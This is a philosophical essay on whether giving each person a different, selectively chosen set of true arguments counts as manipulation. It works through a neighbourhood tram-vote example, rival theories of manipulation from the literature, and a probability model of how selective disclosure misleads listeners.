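# Is private, individually tailored persuasion manipulative?

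## The charge against private, tailored persuasion

Private, individually tailored persuasion means trying to win people over one at a time, giving each person a different argument that is likely to move them. Canvassers, salespeople, lobbyists and doctors have long done this. Targeted advertising extended it to millions of people, and chatbots can now do it in conversation. Even if the persuader never lies and every argument is good, listeners may feel manipulated when they learn what the others heard.

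Whether that feeling reflects a real wrong is a question in the ethics of influence, the part of moral philosophy that asks which ways of changing other people's minds are acceptable. Much of the field treats giving reasons as safe. Mitchell and Douglas (2024) observe in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online* that philosophers usually present rational persuasion as the harmless contrast to manipulation and coercion, typically without defining it. Private tailoring is hard to place in that contrast because it can consist entirely of reasons and still look like a trick.

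### Three neighbours and a tram

A town is about to vote on a tram line. Ana wants it built, so she visits three neighbours, each alone at home. She tells the first, who has asthma, that the air on their street will be cleaner. She tells the second, who keeps a shop, that the stop outside will bring customers. She tells the third, a pensioner, that pensioners will travel free. Ana knows the line will also raise local taxes, but she doesn't tell anyone, and all three neighbours vote yes.

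Her arguments are sound, in the sense that what she says is true and gives each listener a real reason to vote yes. But yes may not be the best vote on balance for any of them, since that depends partly on the tax.

Someone who thinks Ana has done something shabby might put the charge like this:

1. Ana picked what each neighbour would hear, and what to leave out, for its effect on that neighbour.
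2. None of the neighbours could compare what she told him with what she told the others.
3. Ana would not have said all of it to all three together.
4. Anyone who changes another person's mind in this way manipulates that person.
5. So Ana manipulated each of the three.

Most of the philosophy concerns the fourth line, but a defender of Ana can dispute an earlier one. Cleaner air is the most important thing about a tram for someone with asthma, so Ana might have chosen the same argument if she had cared only about relevance. The neighbours live on one street, and nothing prevented them from talking to each other. The third line is weaker than it looks. Cleaner air, more customers and free travel are compatible, and Ana could have announced all three at a public meeting without embarrassment. She would have been less keen to announce the tax rise, or her reason for leaving it out. The third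 line would be much stronger if her arguments conflicted, for example if she had told the neighbour with asthma to expect a quieter street and the shopkeeper to expect a busier one.

*A Too Intimate Internet* (Mitchell, 2024) contains the closest published version of the charge. Its example is Peter, a candidate who refuses to lie or make false promises and campaigns only with well-evidenced arguments, but who uses data on voters to show each of them only the arguments likely to work on that voter. Voters take the part they see for the whole, and Peter ends up with "a multitude of faces". Mitchell objects that Peter misleads people, which may or may not amount to manipulating them. Peter's case also differs from Ana's because he is on the ballot. Voters who see only some of his arguments get a partial picture of what they are voting for, while Ana's neighbours can judge the tram without knowing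 much about her.

### What the words mean

Mitchell and Douglas define influence as intentionally changing someone's attitudes, such as beliefs, intentions, desires and fears. Persuasion is influence that does not depend on force or coercion. It always pushes towards some view, but it need not be one-sided. A climate scientist who lays out the evidence on both sides, confident of where it points, is still persuading.

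Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what a person does. A threat proposes to make someone worse off for refusing, while an offer proposes to make them better off for agreeing. If Ana told the shopkeeper that she would shop elsewhere unless he voted yes, she would make voting no worse for him without changing the case for the tram. Whether this is a threat depends on what "worse off" is measured against. The philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished the course of events people normally expect from the course morality requires. The shopkeeper expects Ana's custom but has no right to it, so she threatens him by the first standard but not the second. Nozick used whichever course the recipient would prefer, and the shopkeeper would prefer to keep Ana's custom, so this counts as a threat. Ana makes no such threat in the original story.

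Manipulation is harder to define. As a working description, it is influence that uses neither force, threats, nor ordinary reason-giving, and that people usually think is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) records no agreement on a more exact definition. Some philosophers see manipulation as bypassing a person's reason, some as trickery, and some as pressure, while a few doubt that any definition covers every case.

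Definitions written for governments have the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that experts often describe manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding", and rational persuasion as using honest and rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. It adds that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart in practice. Ana's case shows why, because she fits both descriptions. Her arguments were honest and rational, and her neighbours endorse the view they came to, but they had no idea how she had decided what to tell them.

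A speaker is sincere when what she presents as a belief or a reason matches what she believes or finds convincing. On an older account, an assertion is insincere if and only if the speaker does not believe it. *The Trouble with Being Sincere* (2020) describes that account as dominant until recently, and as open to persuasive counterexamples. Speakers can also mislead with true statements. In an example from an older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on assertion, someone truthfully reports that a blue Lincoln Continental was outside Mrs Jones's house last night, in order to make the listener wrongly conclude that her own husband has been unfaithful. Ana believes everything she says. Whether she is sincere with the pensioner may depend on whether she finds free travel at all convincing as a reason, and on whether she hopes he will infer that there are no reasons on the other side.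 *Sincerity and Insincerity*, a recent survey, describes a grey area in which speakers are partly sincere, and Ana may be in it.

Epistemic autonomy is a person's capacity and standing to form beliefs by their own judgement of the reasons. Matheson and Lougheed collect rival versions of the idea in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on the subject. At one extreme is a thinker who takes nobody's word for anything, an ideal that some of the philosophers who describe it consider worthless for creatures like us. In Thomas Scanlon's milder version, autonomous people may rely on the judgement of others if they have independent reasons to think it is likely to be right. Sandy Goldberg's version requires a person to judge on reasons she has, appreciate their significance and be able to explain how they bear on the question.

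The asthmatic passes Goldberg's test. He has the reason, sees why it matters, and could explain it. But Matheson and Lougheed also discuss a juror, Sally, who weighs evidence that a judge has already filtered. They argue that Sally lacks autonomy to at least some degree, because she had no say in the filtering. Ana's neighbours had no say in the filtering either. So a person can reason well about everything in front of him and still have lost some control over his thinking earlier.

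"Manipulative", "insincere" and "wrong" are different accusations. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a teenager nags a parent for a new phone. The teenager makes no secret of the aim, yet people commonly call nagging manipulative. Someone who tells a stranger that she adores trams, just to fill a silence, is insincere but isn't trying to get anything from the stranger. An interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is may well be doing the right thing on balance.

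Philosophers therefore distinguish three ways an act can be wrong. An act is *pro tanto* wrong if something counts against it, even if stronger considerations outweigh that. It is *prima facie* wrong if there is a presumption against it, which the circumstances may cancel. It is wrong all things considered if it is still wrong after all the considerations are weighed. Suppose the tram would do the town enough good to excuse Ana's silence about the tax. If her silence is pro tanto wrong, she still had a reason to speak up, and should have done so if she could have won the vote anyway, whereas if it is only prima facie wrong and the tram's benefits cancel the presumption, she had no such reason.

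### Does Ana persuade rationally?

Mitchell and Douglas hold that one person, A, rationally persuades another, B, to adopt an attitude if four conditions hold:

- A brings it about that B adopts the attitude.
- A does so only by giving B reasons for adopting it.
- B adopts it on the basis of recognising at least some of those reasons.
- A intends all of this.

Anything that meets all four conditions is rational persuasion, though other things might be too. Under this definition, a reason is a fact that really counts in favour of the attitude, so a convincing falsehood is not a reason. The persuader must also state the reason openly. Splicing split-second images of damaged lungs into a film does not count as giving someone a reason to stop smoking, although damaged lungs are an excellent reason to stop.

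Ana persuades the pensioner to vote yes by telling him about the free travel, which is a fact and counts in favour. This is not a bribe, because the tram scheme includes free travel whether or not she calls. Mitchell and Douglas exclude threats and bribes because these work by creating a practical reason, and Ana creates none. The pensioner then votes yes because of the free travel, as she intended. If he had done so because he enjoyed the company, she would have failed to persuade him rationally. Mitchell and Douglas describe a similar failure, in which a caller warns someone that her old phone is insecure, and she decides to replace it because the call is so hard to hear.

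Mitchell and Douglas count a climate-change denier who spreads genuine but highly selective evidence as a rational persuader, so long as he presents nothing except evidence. By that standard Ana qualifies with each of her neighbours, even if she won him over partly by keeping quiet about the tax. One could object that the word "only" in their condition rules this out, because keeping quiet is not giving reasons, but Mitchell and Douglas do not read it that way.

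Even so, she may still have acted wrongly. Mitchell and Douglas built the definition to show that persuasion can satisfy it and still be pro tanto wrong, because it interferes with someone's autonomy, leads them into a mistake, treats them as less than an equal, harms them, or comes from someone who had no standing to persuade them. Their examples include campaigns that match messages to audiences.

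If manipulation excludes rational persuasion by definition, Ana cannot have manipulated anyone, and the complaint against her needs another name. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, rejects the exclusion. Breakey's "rational manipulator" argues for a conclusion that she believes to be true and justified. She leaves out a fact that the listener might count heavily against it, because she fears the fact will mislead him. The listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

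Ana comes close to Breakey's persuader, but whether she fits exactly depends on why she kept quiet about the tax rise. Breakey's persuader thinks the missing fact would mislead the listener. Ana may think the tax rise is a good reason to vote no and just not want anyone to consider it, which looks worse, if anything.

### Changing one thing at a time

Tailoring covers several practices that should be considered separately. Ana can tailor her style, speaking slowly to one neighbour and bringing charts to another. Nobody minds when a teacher tailors only style, explaining the same theorem differently to two students. Ana can also tailor her premises, arguing from something the listener already accepts whether or not she accepts it herself. If the shopkeeper thinks a council's first duty is to local business, she starts there. Finally, she can tailor which reasons she gives, as she does in the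 story.

A conversation may also be private in different ways, because nobody else hears it, because nobody records it, or because the listeners never compare notes afterwards. Neighbours who each get a different letter have a perfect record of what they were told, but they won't discover the differences if nobody shows his letter to anyone else. Doorstep chats leave no record, yet the neighbours can still compare notes at the bus stop the next morning. The second line of the charge requires a lack of cross-checking, meaning that nobody compares what Ana told one listener with what she told the others, or puts it to someone able to object.

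The philosopher Anne Barnhill, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recommends finding the specific feature of an influence that provokes the charge of manipulation and asking whether that feature is a problem. Several features of Ana's visits could provoke the charge.

If she told all three neighbours about the tax rise and changed nothing else, Breakey's complaint would no longer apply, because she would not be holding back the fact that counts against her. Each neighbour would still hear only the benefit most likely to win him over, but failing to tell a shopkeeper about asthma seems a minor wrong at most. If she instead hid the tax rise and gave all three the same argument about clean air, the complaint would apply again, even though she had stopped tailoring. Much of what looks suspicious about her tailoring therefore comes from the omission, which she could also have made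 in a public speech.

In public, though, somebody might have answered back. Ana could make all her arguments to the three neighbours together, still without mentioning the tax. If the shopkeeper had read the council's plans, he could bring up the tax, and the other two would then know about it as well. The neighbours would be better protected even though Ana was no more candid than before.

How much time the persuader has also matters. If Ana has two minutes on each doorstep, she can fairly lead with her best point, and Breakey does not count that as manipulation. She loses that excuse if she calls every week for two months and never mentions the tax. Mitchell rejects the same excuse in Peter's case, because a campaign that shows a voter one argument over and over saves no time by leaving out the others.

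Suppose instead that Ana wears a Yes campaign badge. People expect advocates to argue one side, and Breakey holds that a listener with compelling reason to expect omissions is not a victim of rational manipulation, because he can look elsewhere for the rest. Courts, for example, tell jurors that rules keep certain kinds of evidence from them. A neighbour who drops in for coffee without a badge gives no such warning. But the badge is only a partial remedy, because it shows the pensioner that Ana is partisan, not that the man next door heard something different.

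The charge is hardest to defend if Ana visits only the pensioner, tells him exactly what she told him before, and goes home. He has nobody to compare notes with, so the second and third lines of the charge don't apply. If she manipulated him, she did it in that one conversation, and visiting the other two neighbours would add victims without changing what she did to him. If she didn't, it is hard to see how a chat next door an hour later could turn it into manipulation. To keep the whole charge, someone has to say either that the wrong is done to the three neighbours together, or that Ana was already counting on nobody comparing notes when she spoke to the pensioner.

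## How sound arguments can be used to manipulate

Ana told the pensioner one true thing, and he voted yes because he saw that it counted in favour of the tram. If she manipulated him, she did it with a good argument. Gorin (2014) argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that people can manipulate others this way, contrary to what Gorin describes as the dominant view of manipulation.

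### Getting round someone's reason

On the dominant view, manipulators always bypass or subvert the rational capacities of the people they influence. These are the abilities to revise beliefs logically, weigh options against one's own values, take in new information and act on the result. The view fits some clear cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of subliminal advertising, imagined as far more effective than it probably is. An advertiser who could make people want a drink by flashing a message too fast for anyone to notice would be manipulating them without involving their judgement.

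Gorin suspects that the view that manipulation bypasses or subverts reason looks better than it is because people assume that manipulation is bad and rational persuasion is fine, so nothing can be both. Gorin tests the view by trying out several meanings of "bypass" and "subvert".

In the clearest cases of bypassing, the manipulator doesn't engage the victim's judgement at all. Harry Frankfurt imagined a man called Black who can control another man's choices by acting directly on that man's brain. Alfred Mele imagined a dean who hires psychologists to brainwash a professor into working harder. Ordinary manipulators can't control people this way and usually need their victims to think. Gorin's example is Jones, a presidential candidate who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to attract religious conservatives. He needs those voters to infer that he is like them and that they therefore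 have a reason to vote for him, and he wouldn't quote Scripture if he thought they couldn't make that inference.

Perhaps Jones instead subverts his voters' reason, which might mean stirring up a state of mind in which it can't work properly. Officials do this if they frighten the public before announcing a security bill, so that people give too much weight to safety and too little to what is in the bill. But some manipulators don't change the victim's state of mind and instead exploit a flaw that is already there. Gorin's Dr Rasmussin has a ninety-year-old patient, Ms Jackson, who demands an expensive treatment he doesn't intend to give her. He tells her that 10 percent of patients don't survive it, rather than that 90 percent do, and she decides against it. Both figures are true, and he did nothing to upset her.

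Gorin next tries a looser definition, on which an influence subverts someone's reason if it stops her reason from serving its function, which is to help her achieve her own ends. Ms Jackson wants to live as long as she can, and the doctor's choice of words leads her to decide against that aim, so her case fits this definition. But a doctor might use the same trick to help a severely depressed patient make a choice that he endorses on reflection but finds hard to make while he is ill. Gorin counts this as manipulation too, although the trick helps the patient reason well.

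The heir is a more troubling exception. James will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques believes in God and thinks that without God he would have no reason to go on living. James presents him with the most powerful arguments he can find against God's existence, hoping that they will lead to his death, and they do. Jacques reflects calmly and acts on his own values. This is a very pure case of tailoring, because most people could hear the same arguments without harm, and James chooses them for what Jacques will do if he accepts the conclusion.

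One might reply that Jacques was wrong about what makes life worth living, so his reasoning did go astray. That suggests a still wider meaning, on which reason is supposed to guide people towards what they really have reason to do, whatever they believe. This is close to a view that the philosopher Claudia Mills proposed in 1995, that a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, or faulty arguments disguised as sound ones. James doesn't quite do this, since he never says that God's absence is a reason to die. Gorin therefore extends the definition to include people who exploit a mistake the victim is already making.

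But Mills also writes that manipulators treat reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", and that a bad reason can work as well as a good one. Gorin points out that if manipulators care only about what works, they will use good reasons whenever those work better, and gives two cases in which they do.

In "Trust Me", a man plans to tell you a lie in two months. The lie is so outrageous that he isn't sure you will believe it, so he tries to earn your trust first. He gives you sensible advice, convinces you of various things with sound arguments, makes true claims that you can easily check, and criticises other people when they lie. Just before the two months are up, he has to leave the country for good, and he never tells the lie. Gorin thinks that if you later discovered the plan in his journal, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you all along. Yet he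 had fully engaged your reason and pointed you towards true beliefs and good decisions.

In Gorin's example "Global Warming", Candidate Green runs for president only because she wants to cut greenhouse gas emissions, but she knows she can't win if she openly makes this the main plank of her platform. So she asks polling experts what voters care about, and decides in advance to adopt whatever policies on other issues will help her win, whether or not she supports them. She argues persuasively for these policies, wins, and starts cutting emissions aggressively, although most of her voters oppose this. Gorin adds that the popular policies were in fact the right ones. Her voters acted on good reasons, but she still seems to have manipulated them.

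If Gorin is right about either case, the soundness of Ana's arguments doesn't clear her.

### Mistakes, secrets and indifference

Robert Noggle has worked on a rival theory for three decades. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) covers cases as varied as lies, temptation, playing on emotions, and a prank that B. F. Skinner's students supposedly played on him. They paid attention only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. Noggle argues that in all these cases, the manipulator tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions go wrong by the manipulator's own standards. A belief goes wrong if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can go wrong too, when someone dwells on something that hardly matters. Iago, for example, gives Othello false beliefs, baseless suspicions and emotions to match.

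Nagging is harder to explain this way, because a parent can give in to it without believing or feeling anything inappropriate. Noggle (2025) argues in *Manipulation* that all ordinary manipulation induces some kind of mistake. One such mistake is akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement, and Noggle thinks that pressure like nagging works by producing it. This may not cover every case. A parent who decides that a quiet evening is worth the price of a phone has given in to nagging, but hasn't obviously acted against her better judgement.

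In the draft *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill adapts Noggle's 1996 theory but worries that it covers too much. In one of Barnhill's invented cases, Karl Rove wants President George W. Bush to approve some harsh security policies. Rove tells him that tough-looking decisions will get him re-elected, which Rove knows he wants. In another, Dick Cheney gets Bush to approve the same policies by flattering his image of himself as a cowboy who makes the hard choices. Barnhill counts only Cheney as a manipulator, because an appeal to self-interest isn't manipulative even if it makes someone more selfish than he ought to be. Both men tailor what they say to Bush, but Rove finds a consideration that matters to him, while Cheney finds an insecurity. When Ana tells the shopkeeper about new customers, she is much more like Rove.

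Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who write about online manipulation, define manipulation as influence that you aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Dr Rasmussin's choice of statistic is a good example, because few patients would notice that the wording had swayed them. The theory also explains why people find it creepy to learn what information about them was used to select what a website showed them.

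Some manipulators, however, do not hide what they are doing. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows a case from Barnhill in which a father thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter to visit. He tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. She may know what he is doing. Klenk's own example is Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows why they appear and tries to ignore them, but she begins to have doubts.

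Klenk has a further objection, though it isn't decisive. If manipulation has to stay hidden, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride hasn't manipulated her if she sees through him. Whether he has manipulated her then depends on how alert she is, and Klenk fears that governments would respond by educating the public and leaving the salesmen alone. But someone who fires at a man and misses hasn't murdered him, and nobody concludes from this that murder is the victim's responsibility. The father and the baby adverts are more of a problem for the theory.

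Klenk's own theory develops Mills's remark about levers. Suppose A chooses a method of getting B to do, think or feel something. According to Klenk, A manipulates B if A disregards whether the method will reveal to B whatever reasons B has for doing, thinking or feeling it. A can manipulate B in this way while caring about B. For example, a school cafeteria manager might put the salad in the most prominent place so that pupils eat more of it. Even if he cares a great deal about their health, he manipulates them on Klenk's theory, because he hasn't tried to show them any reason to eat salad.

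Klenk first called this fault carelessness but switched to "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because the older word made people think of someone lazy, and many manipulators plan with great care. The fault resembles what Frankfurt called bullshit, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Gorin has moved in a similar direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Gorin's 2018 definition of manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons".

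Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, gives a case that fits the theory well. A politician finds that voters care about the environment. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and they elect her, but she doesn't care about it at all. Klenk thinks she manipulated them, and it isn't easy to explain why without mentioning her indifference.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Sarah Buss rejects the common view that manipulation, when it is wrong, is wrong because it undermines autonomy. Buss argues that a manipulator usually needs the victim to make a choice, and so doesn't take the choice away. Buss also argues that an autonomous person wouldn't refuse all manipulation, since people who are falling in love manipulate each other quite a lot, often with happy results. Defenders of the autonomy view can answer that false information makes it harder for people to achieve the ends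 they have chosen, which is a kind of loss of autonomy.

If Buss is right, the wrong of manipulation may lie in how the manipulator treats the victim, perhaps as less than an equal. This would explain why the journal in "Trust Me" is so unpleasant to read. You thought you and the other man were talking things over, while he was carrying out a plan in which you had a part you knew nothing about. Drawing on Kant, Massimo Renzo makes the related point that a manipulator uses the victim's ability to reason for his own ends rather than disabling it. But unequal treatment is too broad to define manipulation, since a surgeon who barks orders at a nurse treats her as an inferior without manipulating her.

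### Are the arguments at fault, or only the motive?

The man in "Trust Me" hides his motives, and so do Green and James. A sceptic could say that only this deception is wrong, and not their use of sound arguments.

Radim Bělohrad has turned this into a general theory. In the reconstruction Cohen (2023) gives in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, Bělohrad argues that all manipulation is deception because all manipulators conceal their true intentions, which gives the other person a false belief about those intentions.

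Cohen rejects both premises. He argues that manipulators don't always hide their intentions. A mother asks her daughter how she can behave like this after all the hardship of raising her. The daughter sees what her mother is doing and resents it, but still does what her mother wants. Cohen also argues that leaving someone ignorant isn't always deceiving them. A customer who doesn't tell a shopkeeper why she wants a ladder hasn't deceived him. Cohen cites Thomas Carson's view that withholding information can be deceptive if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation to provide it.

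So deception about motives isn't essential to manipulation, but it may still be what makes Gorin's cases manipulative. To test this, suppose the man in "Trust Me" tells you on the first day that he will give you good advice for two months so that you will believe a lie at the end. If he then proves to you that your boiler is leaking, you should still get it repaired, for the same reason as before, but you won't trust him. In the original case, then, he used sound arguments to manipulate you into trusting him. It is much less clear that he manipulated you into repairing the boiler. Gorin holds that when you make a good choice because of the man's advice, the choice is at least partly a product of manipulation. That seems doubtful if the advice would have been just as convincing had you known his motives.

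Green's case is different. If she told voters that she backed the popular policies only to get elected and really wanted to cut emissions, her arguments for those policies would be just as good. But people who opposed the cuts would have a new reason not to vote for her. She was hiding something about what they were voting for, as well as about herself. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were correct, but it doesn't follow that voting for Green was. "Global Warming" is therefore a less clear example of manipulation by good argument than "Trust Me", though it is closer to Ana's silence about the tax.

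James might not need to hide anything. If he admitted that he stood to inherit, Jacques could fairly suspect him of leaving out the best replies, but the admission wouldn't weaken a strong argument. Klenk discusses another of Gorin's cases, in which a man competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion keeps offering her drinks and makes no secret of why. He succeeds, and he seems to manipulate her. James could perhaps succeed just as openly. But what James does is so cruel that anyone who calls it manipulation may just be reacting to the cruelty.

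Noggle can accept most of this. In "Trust Me", you did make a mistake, because you believed that the man was being honest with you. So the case isn't a counterexample to the idea that manipulators always get people to go wrong. Gorin replies that you had good reason to trust the man, and that he left the country before telling the lie that would have been a reason to distrust him. But suppose a burglar befriends you in order to copy your key, and the police arrest him for something else before he can use it. You still had a reason not to lend him the key, even though you didn't know it and he never broke in. In any case, Noggle's 1996 definition concerns what a manipulator attempts, so it doesn't matter that the man left early.

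Klenk's politician seems a harder case, because her voters accept good arguments for a true conclusion. One could say that they broke a rule against acting on insincere influence. Klenk objects that this is circular, or close to it, because it defines manipulation as trying to make someone break a rule against being manipulated. A simpler defence is that if the politician wants voters to think she cares about the environment, she wants them to believe something false, and we can see what is wrong with a false belief without a theory of manipulation.

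The difficulty comes back if the voters have no opinion about her feelings and she knows it. Suppose they care only about what she will do, and she will do what she says. Then Noggle can't point to a mistake. But it is also far from obvious that she has manipulated anyone, since she found out what people wanted, argued for it well and gave it to them.

"Trust Me" shows that people can manipulate someone by giving him sound arguments. It doesn't show that offering a sound argument from a bad motive is enough to manipulate him into accepting its conclusion. Ana's defenders need to deny only this second claim, since her motive is that she wants a tram.

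### Advocates and teachers

Klenk's theory has the opposite problem from Noggle's. It threatens to make manipulators of nearly everyone who persuades people for a living.

A mathematics teacher is the easier case. He picks the explanation that works, but for him an explanation works only if the student comes to see why the theorem is true. If he got the right answer out of her with a trick, he would have failed. He chose his method because it reveals reasons, so on Klenk's original definition he isn't manipulating her.

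He is less safe on the version in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, which replaces that definition with two conditions:

- If the method had not revealed reasons to the listener, the speaker would have chosen a different one.
- If the speaker uses the method, it does reveal reasons to the listener.

Treating every speaker who fails either condition as manipulative is too broad. A devoted teacher whose explanation confuses the whole class fails the second condition, but nobody would call him manipulative.

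Klenk added the second condition because of an imaginary case involving Mr Spock, the strictly logical character from *Star Trek*. If you can influence Spock only by sending him written proofs, every method open to you reveals reasons, so you can't fail the first condition however bad your motives are. Klenk thinks it should still be possible to manipulate him, but the second condition doesn't seem to help, since the proofs do reveal reasons. A speaker who tailors her persuasion but uses only sound arguments is in much the same position as someone writing to Spock. Anyone who wants to call her manipulative will have to look at her aims or at what she leaves out.

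Hired advocates are harder to excuse. A barrister is paid to win, may think her client is guilty, and picks the arguments most likely to move the jury, so she might well use a weak argument if it would work better than a strong one. Klenk says that a marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine doesn't manipulate passers-by, even if she has no interest in their lives. That seems right, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory. If the marketer would have used a picture of a smiling family had it sold more medicine, she fails Klenk's first condition, even though the passers-by read the same true words either way.

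Klenk concedes that a great many sales will count as manipulative, but replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. Gorin agrees, and thinks it isn't always even pro tanto wrong. Klenk also allows that coercion may be a form of manipulation, which goes against ordinary usage. These views are consistent, but they make "manipulative" much less useful as an accusation. If barristers and honest posters are manipulative, proving that Ana was too would show very little about whether she wronged her neighbours.

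The barrister still differs from the man in "Trust Me". Jurors expect her to argue only one side, much as a neighbour would on seeing a campaign badge, and they don't have to take her word for anything. The man wanted you to take his word, so his indifference to the truth was dangerous because, when the lie came, you would have had little except his record to go on. Such indifference seems to matter most when the listener is relying on the speaker's judgement, which a theory about the speaker alone will leave out.

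### Back to the tram

The theories give different verdicts on Ana, and it takes only one added fact to change each of them.

| What manipulation is | Did Ana manipulate her neighbours? | A fact that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing or subverting reason | Probably not. Each neighbour weighs a real benefit. | She frightens the neighbour with asthma until he can't think about anything else. |
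| Offering bad reasons as good ones (Mills) | No. The benefits are real. | She knows that the council is about to scrap free travel. |
| Inducing a mistake (Noggle) | Yes, if she hopes they will assume that the tram costs them nothing. | She thinks they already know about the tax. |
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Probably not. They know she is trying to persuade them, and can ask next door what else she said. | She picks each argument using a file of personal data that they don't know exists. |
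| Indifference to whether the method reveals reasons (Klenk) | Not on the facts so far. She tells them why the tram would be good for them. | She would have spread a silly rumour instead if it had worked better. |
| Treating someone as less than an equal | Perhaps. She decides for them which costs they will think about. | She says that she is giving only the case in favour, and offers to answer questions about the costs. |

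The verdict in the first row assumes one of the narrower meanings of "subvert". On the widest meaning, Ana subverts her neighbours' reason if the tax is high enough to make "no" the right vote and her silence keeps them from seeing that. She would then be a manipulator if the tax is high but not if it is low, even though she said and intended the same things in both cases. Noggle's theory avoids this oddity because it makes manipulation depend on what she was trying to do. If she kept quiet so that the pensioner would think the free travel had no downside, she was using a sound argument to try to get him to make a mistake.

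## Choosing which reasons each listener hears

Ana didn't tell the pensioner anything false, but he may still conclude that the tram will cost him nothing. People draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out as well as what she says. If he assumes that a neighbour who knew of a drawback would have mentioned it, her silence about the tax can mislead him as badly as a lie.

### A politician with three audiences

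Mills described a politician who campaigns this way. In a blue-collar neighbourhood suffering from a recession, he talks about creating jobs and doesn't tell the conservative voters there that he supports gay rights. He tells a gay and lesbian lobbying group about that support, but doesn't mention that he plans to cut government spending on AIDS research. He announces the cuts at a rally of Citizens Against the Deficit.

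Mills finds this acceptable. No politician can discuss every policy at every event, so it is reasonable for him to choose the ones his audience considers most important. Mitchell and Douglas reply that this politician instead avoids subjects that would lose him votes. The conservative voters may care as much about gay rights as about jobs, and the lobbying group may care just as much about AIDS research. Each audience may also expect him to cover whatever matters most to it, so the lobbying group may take his silence on AIDS research to mean that he has no important plans for it. Mitchell and Douglas conclude that he plausibly misleads his audiences and arguably uses them as tools for getting elected.

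We can test whose description fits a particular politician by asking whether he would have mentioned the policy he left out if it had been popular. If he would have told the lobbying group about a planned increase in spending on AIDS research, lack of time doesn't explain why he kept quiet about the cut. But if the group had asked him to speak about marriage law, and he would have left out research either way, he can use Mills's excuse.

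Real politicians do something similar. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research comparing the letters that US senators sent to constituents with opposite views on immigration. Some senators sent both constituents much the same letter, but most added details that suggested agreement, whether or not the senator actually agreed. A senator might tell a supporter of immigration about her amendment to allow more green cards for the parents of citizens, and tell an opponent that she voted for more money for border security. The researchers wrote that senators "convey different faces to different audiences" without being openly dishonest. In the senators' defence, someone who writes in about border security presumably wants to hear about it, though he probably also wants to know about her green card amendment.

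A persuader can get the same result without adapting anything he says. Peter, the candidate who uses only well-evidenced arguments, could write them all in advance and let an algorithm decide who sees which. Mitchell describes this as tailoring the audience to the arguments. Peter shows nothing to people who will never vote for him, partly because they might start working out objections. It is no defence for him to say that he never changed a word for anyone, because it makes no difference to a voter whether he wrote an advert specially for her or wrote it for nobody in particular and sent it only to people like her. Either way, she sees that advert rather than the others because it is the one likely to work on her.

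Mitchell explains what is wrong with this using the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should be as informative as the purpose of the conversation requires. Suppose a driver asks you the way to the station, and you say it is at the end of the next road without adding that the road is one-way and he can't drive down it. He will assume he can, because he expects you would have told him otherwise. Peter breaks the rule without telling anyone, whereas Grice allowed people to opt out of a rule openly, for example by saying that they can't go into everything, so that nobody need be misled.

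The comparison with the driver is imperfect, because he asked for help and you had no reason to misdirect him. A voter looking at a campaign advert knows that the candidate wants something from her, and she may not expect the advert to be as informative as directions to the station. How badly Peter misleads her depends on how she assumes he chose his arguments, and a simple probability model shows how much that assumption can matter.

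### Three facts out of ten

Suppose that ten facts bear on the claim that the tram would be good for the town. Each fact has a 2/3 chance of favouring the claim if it is true and a 1/3 chance if it is false, and the facts are otherwise independent. The listener starts by thinking the claim is as likely to be true as false. The persuader knows all ten facts and tells him three favourable ones.

If he takes these as a random sample, he compares how likely three favourable facts would be in each case:

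(2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3) ÷ (1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3) = 8/27 ÷ 1/27 = 8

He started with even odds, so he now thinks the odds are 8 to 1 that the claim is true, which is a probability of 89%.

Now suppose he knows that the persuader had time for only three facts, searched all ten for favourable ones, and would have presented three whenever three existed. Then he learns only that at least three of the ten are favourable. The probability of that is 1 minus the chances of there being none, one or two. There are 45 ways to pick two facts out of ten, so if the claim is true, the chance that exactly two are favourable is 45 × (2/3)² × (1/3)⁸, or 180/59,049.

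| Favourable facts among the ten | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/59,049 | 1,024/59,049 |
| One | 20/59,049 | 5,120/59,049 |
| Two | 180/59,049 | 11,520/59,049 |
| Three or more | 58,848/59,049 | 41,385/59,049 |

The odds are now 58,848 to 41,385, or about 1.42 to 1, which is a probability of 59%. He learns much less from the three facts than before because the persuader could have found three favourable ones 70% of the time even if the claim were false.

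The situation is worse if the persuader had time for all ten facts and would have mentioned every favourable one, because the other seven must then be unfavourable. Each favourable fact doubles the odds and each unfavourable one halves them, so the odds are 1 to 16 and the probability is about 6%.

The same three true facts therefore support a confidence of 89%, 59% or 6%, depending on how the persuader chose them. The listener's arithmetic is correct in each case, so he goes wrong only if he misjudges how she chose the facts. He can misjudge an honest speaker too. If she mentioned the first three facts that came to mind and he suspects her of picking them selectively, his confidence will be 59% when it should be 89%.

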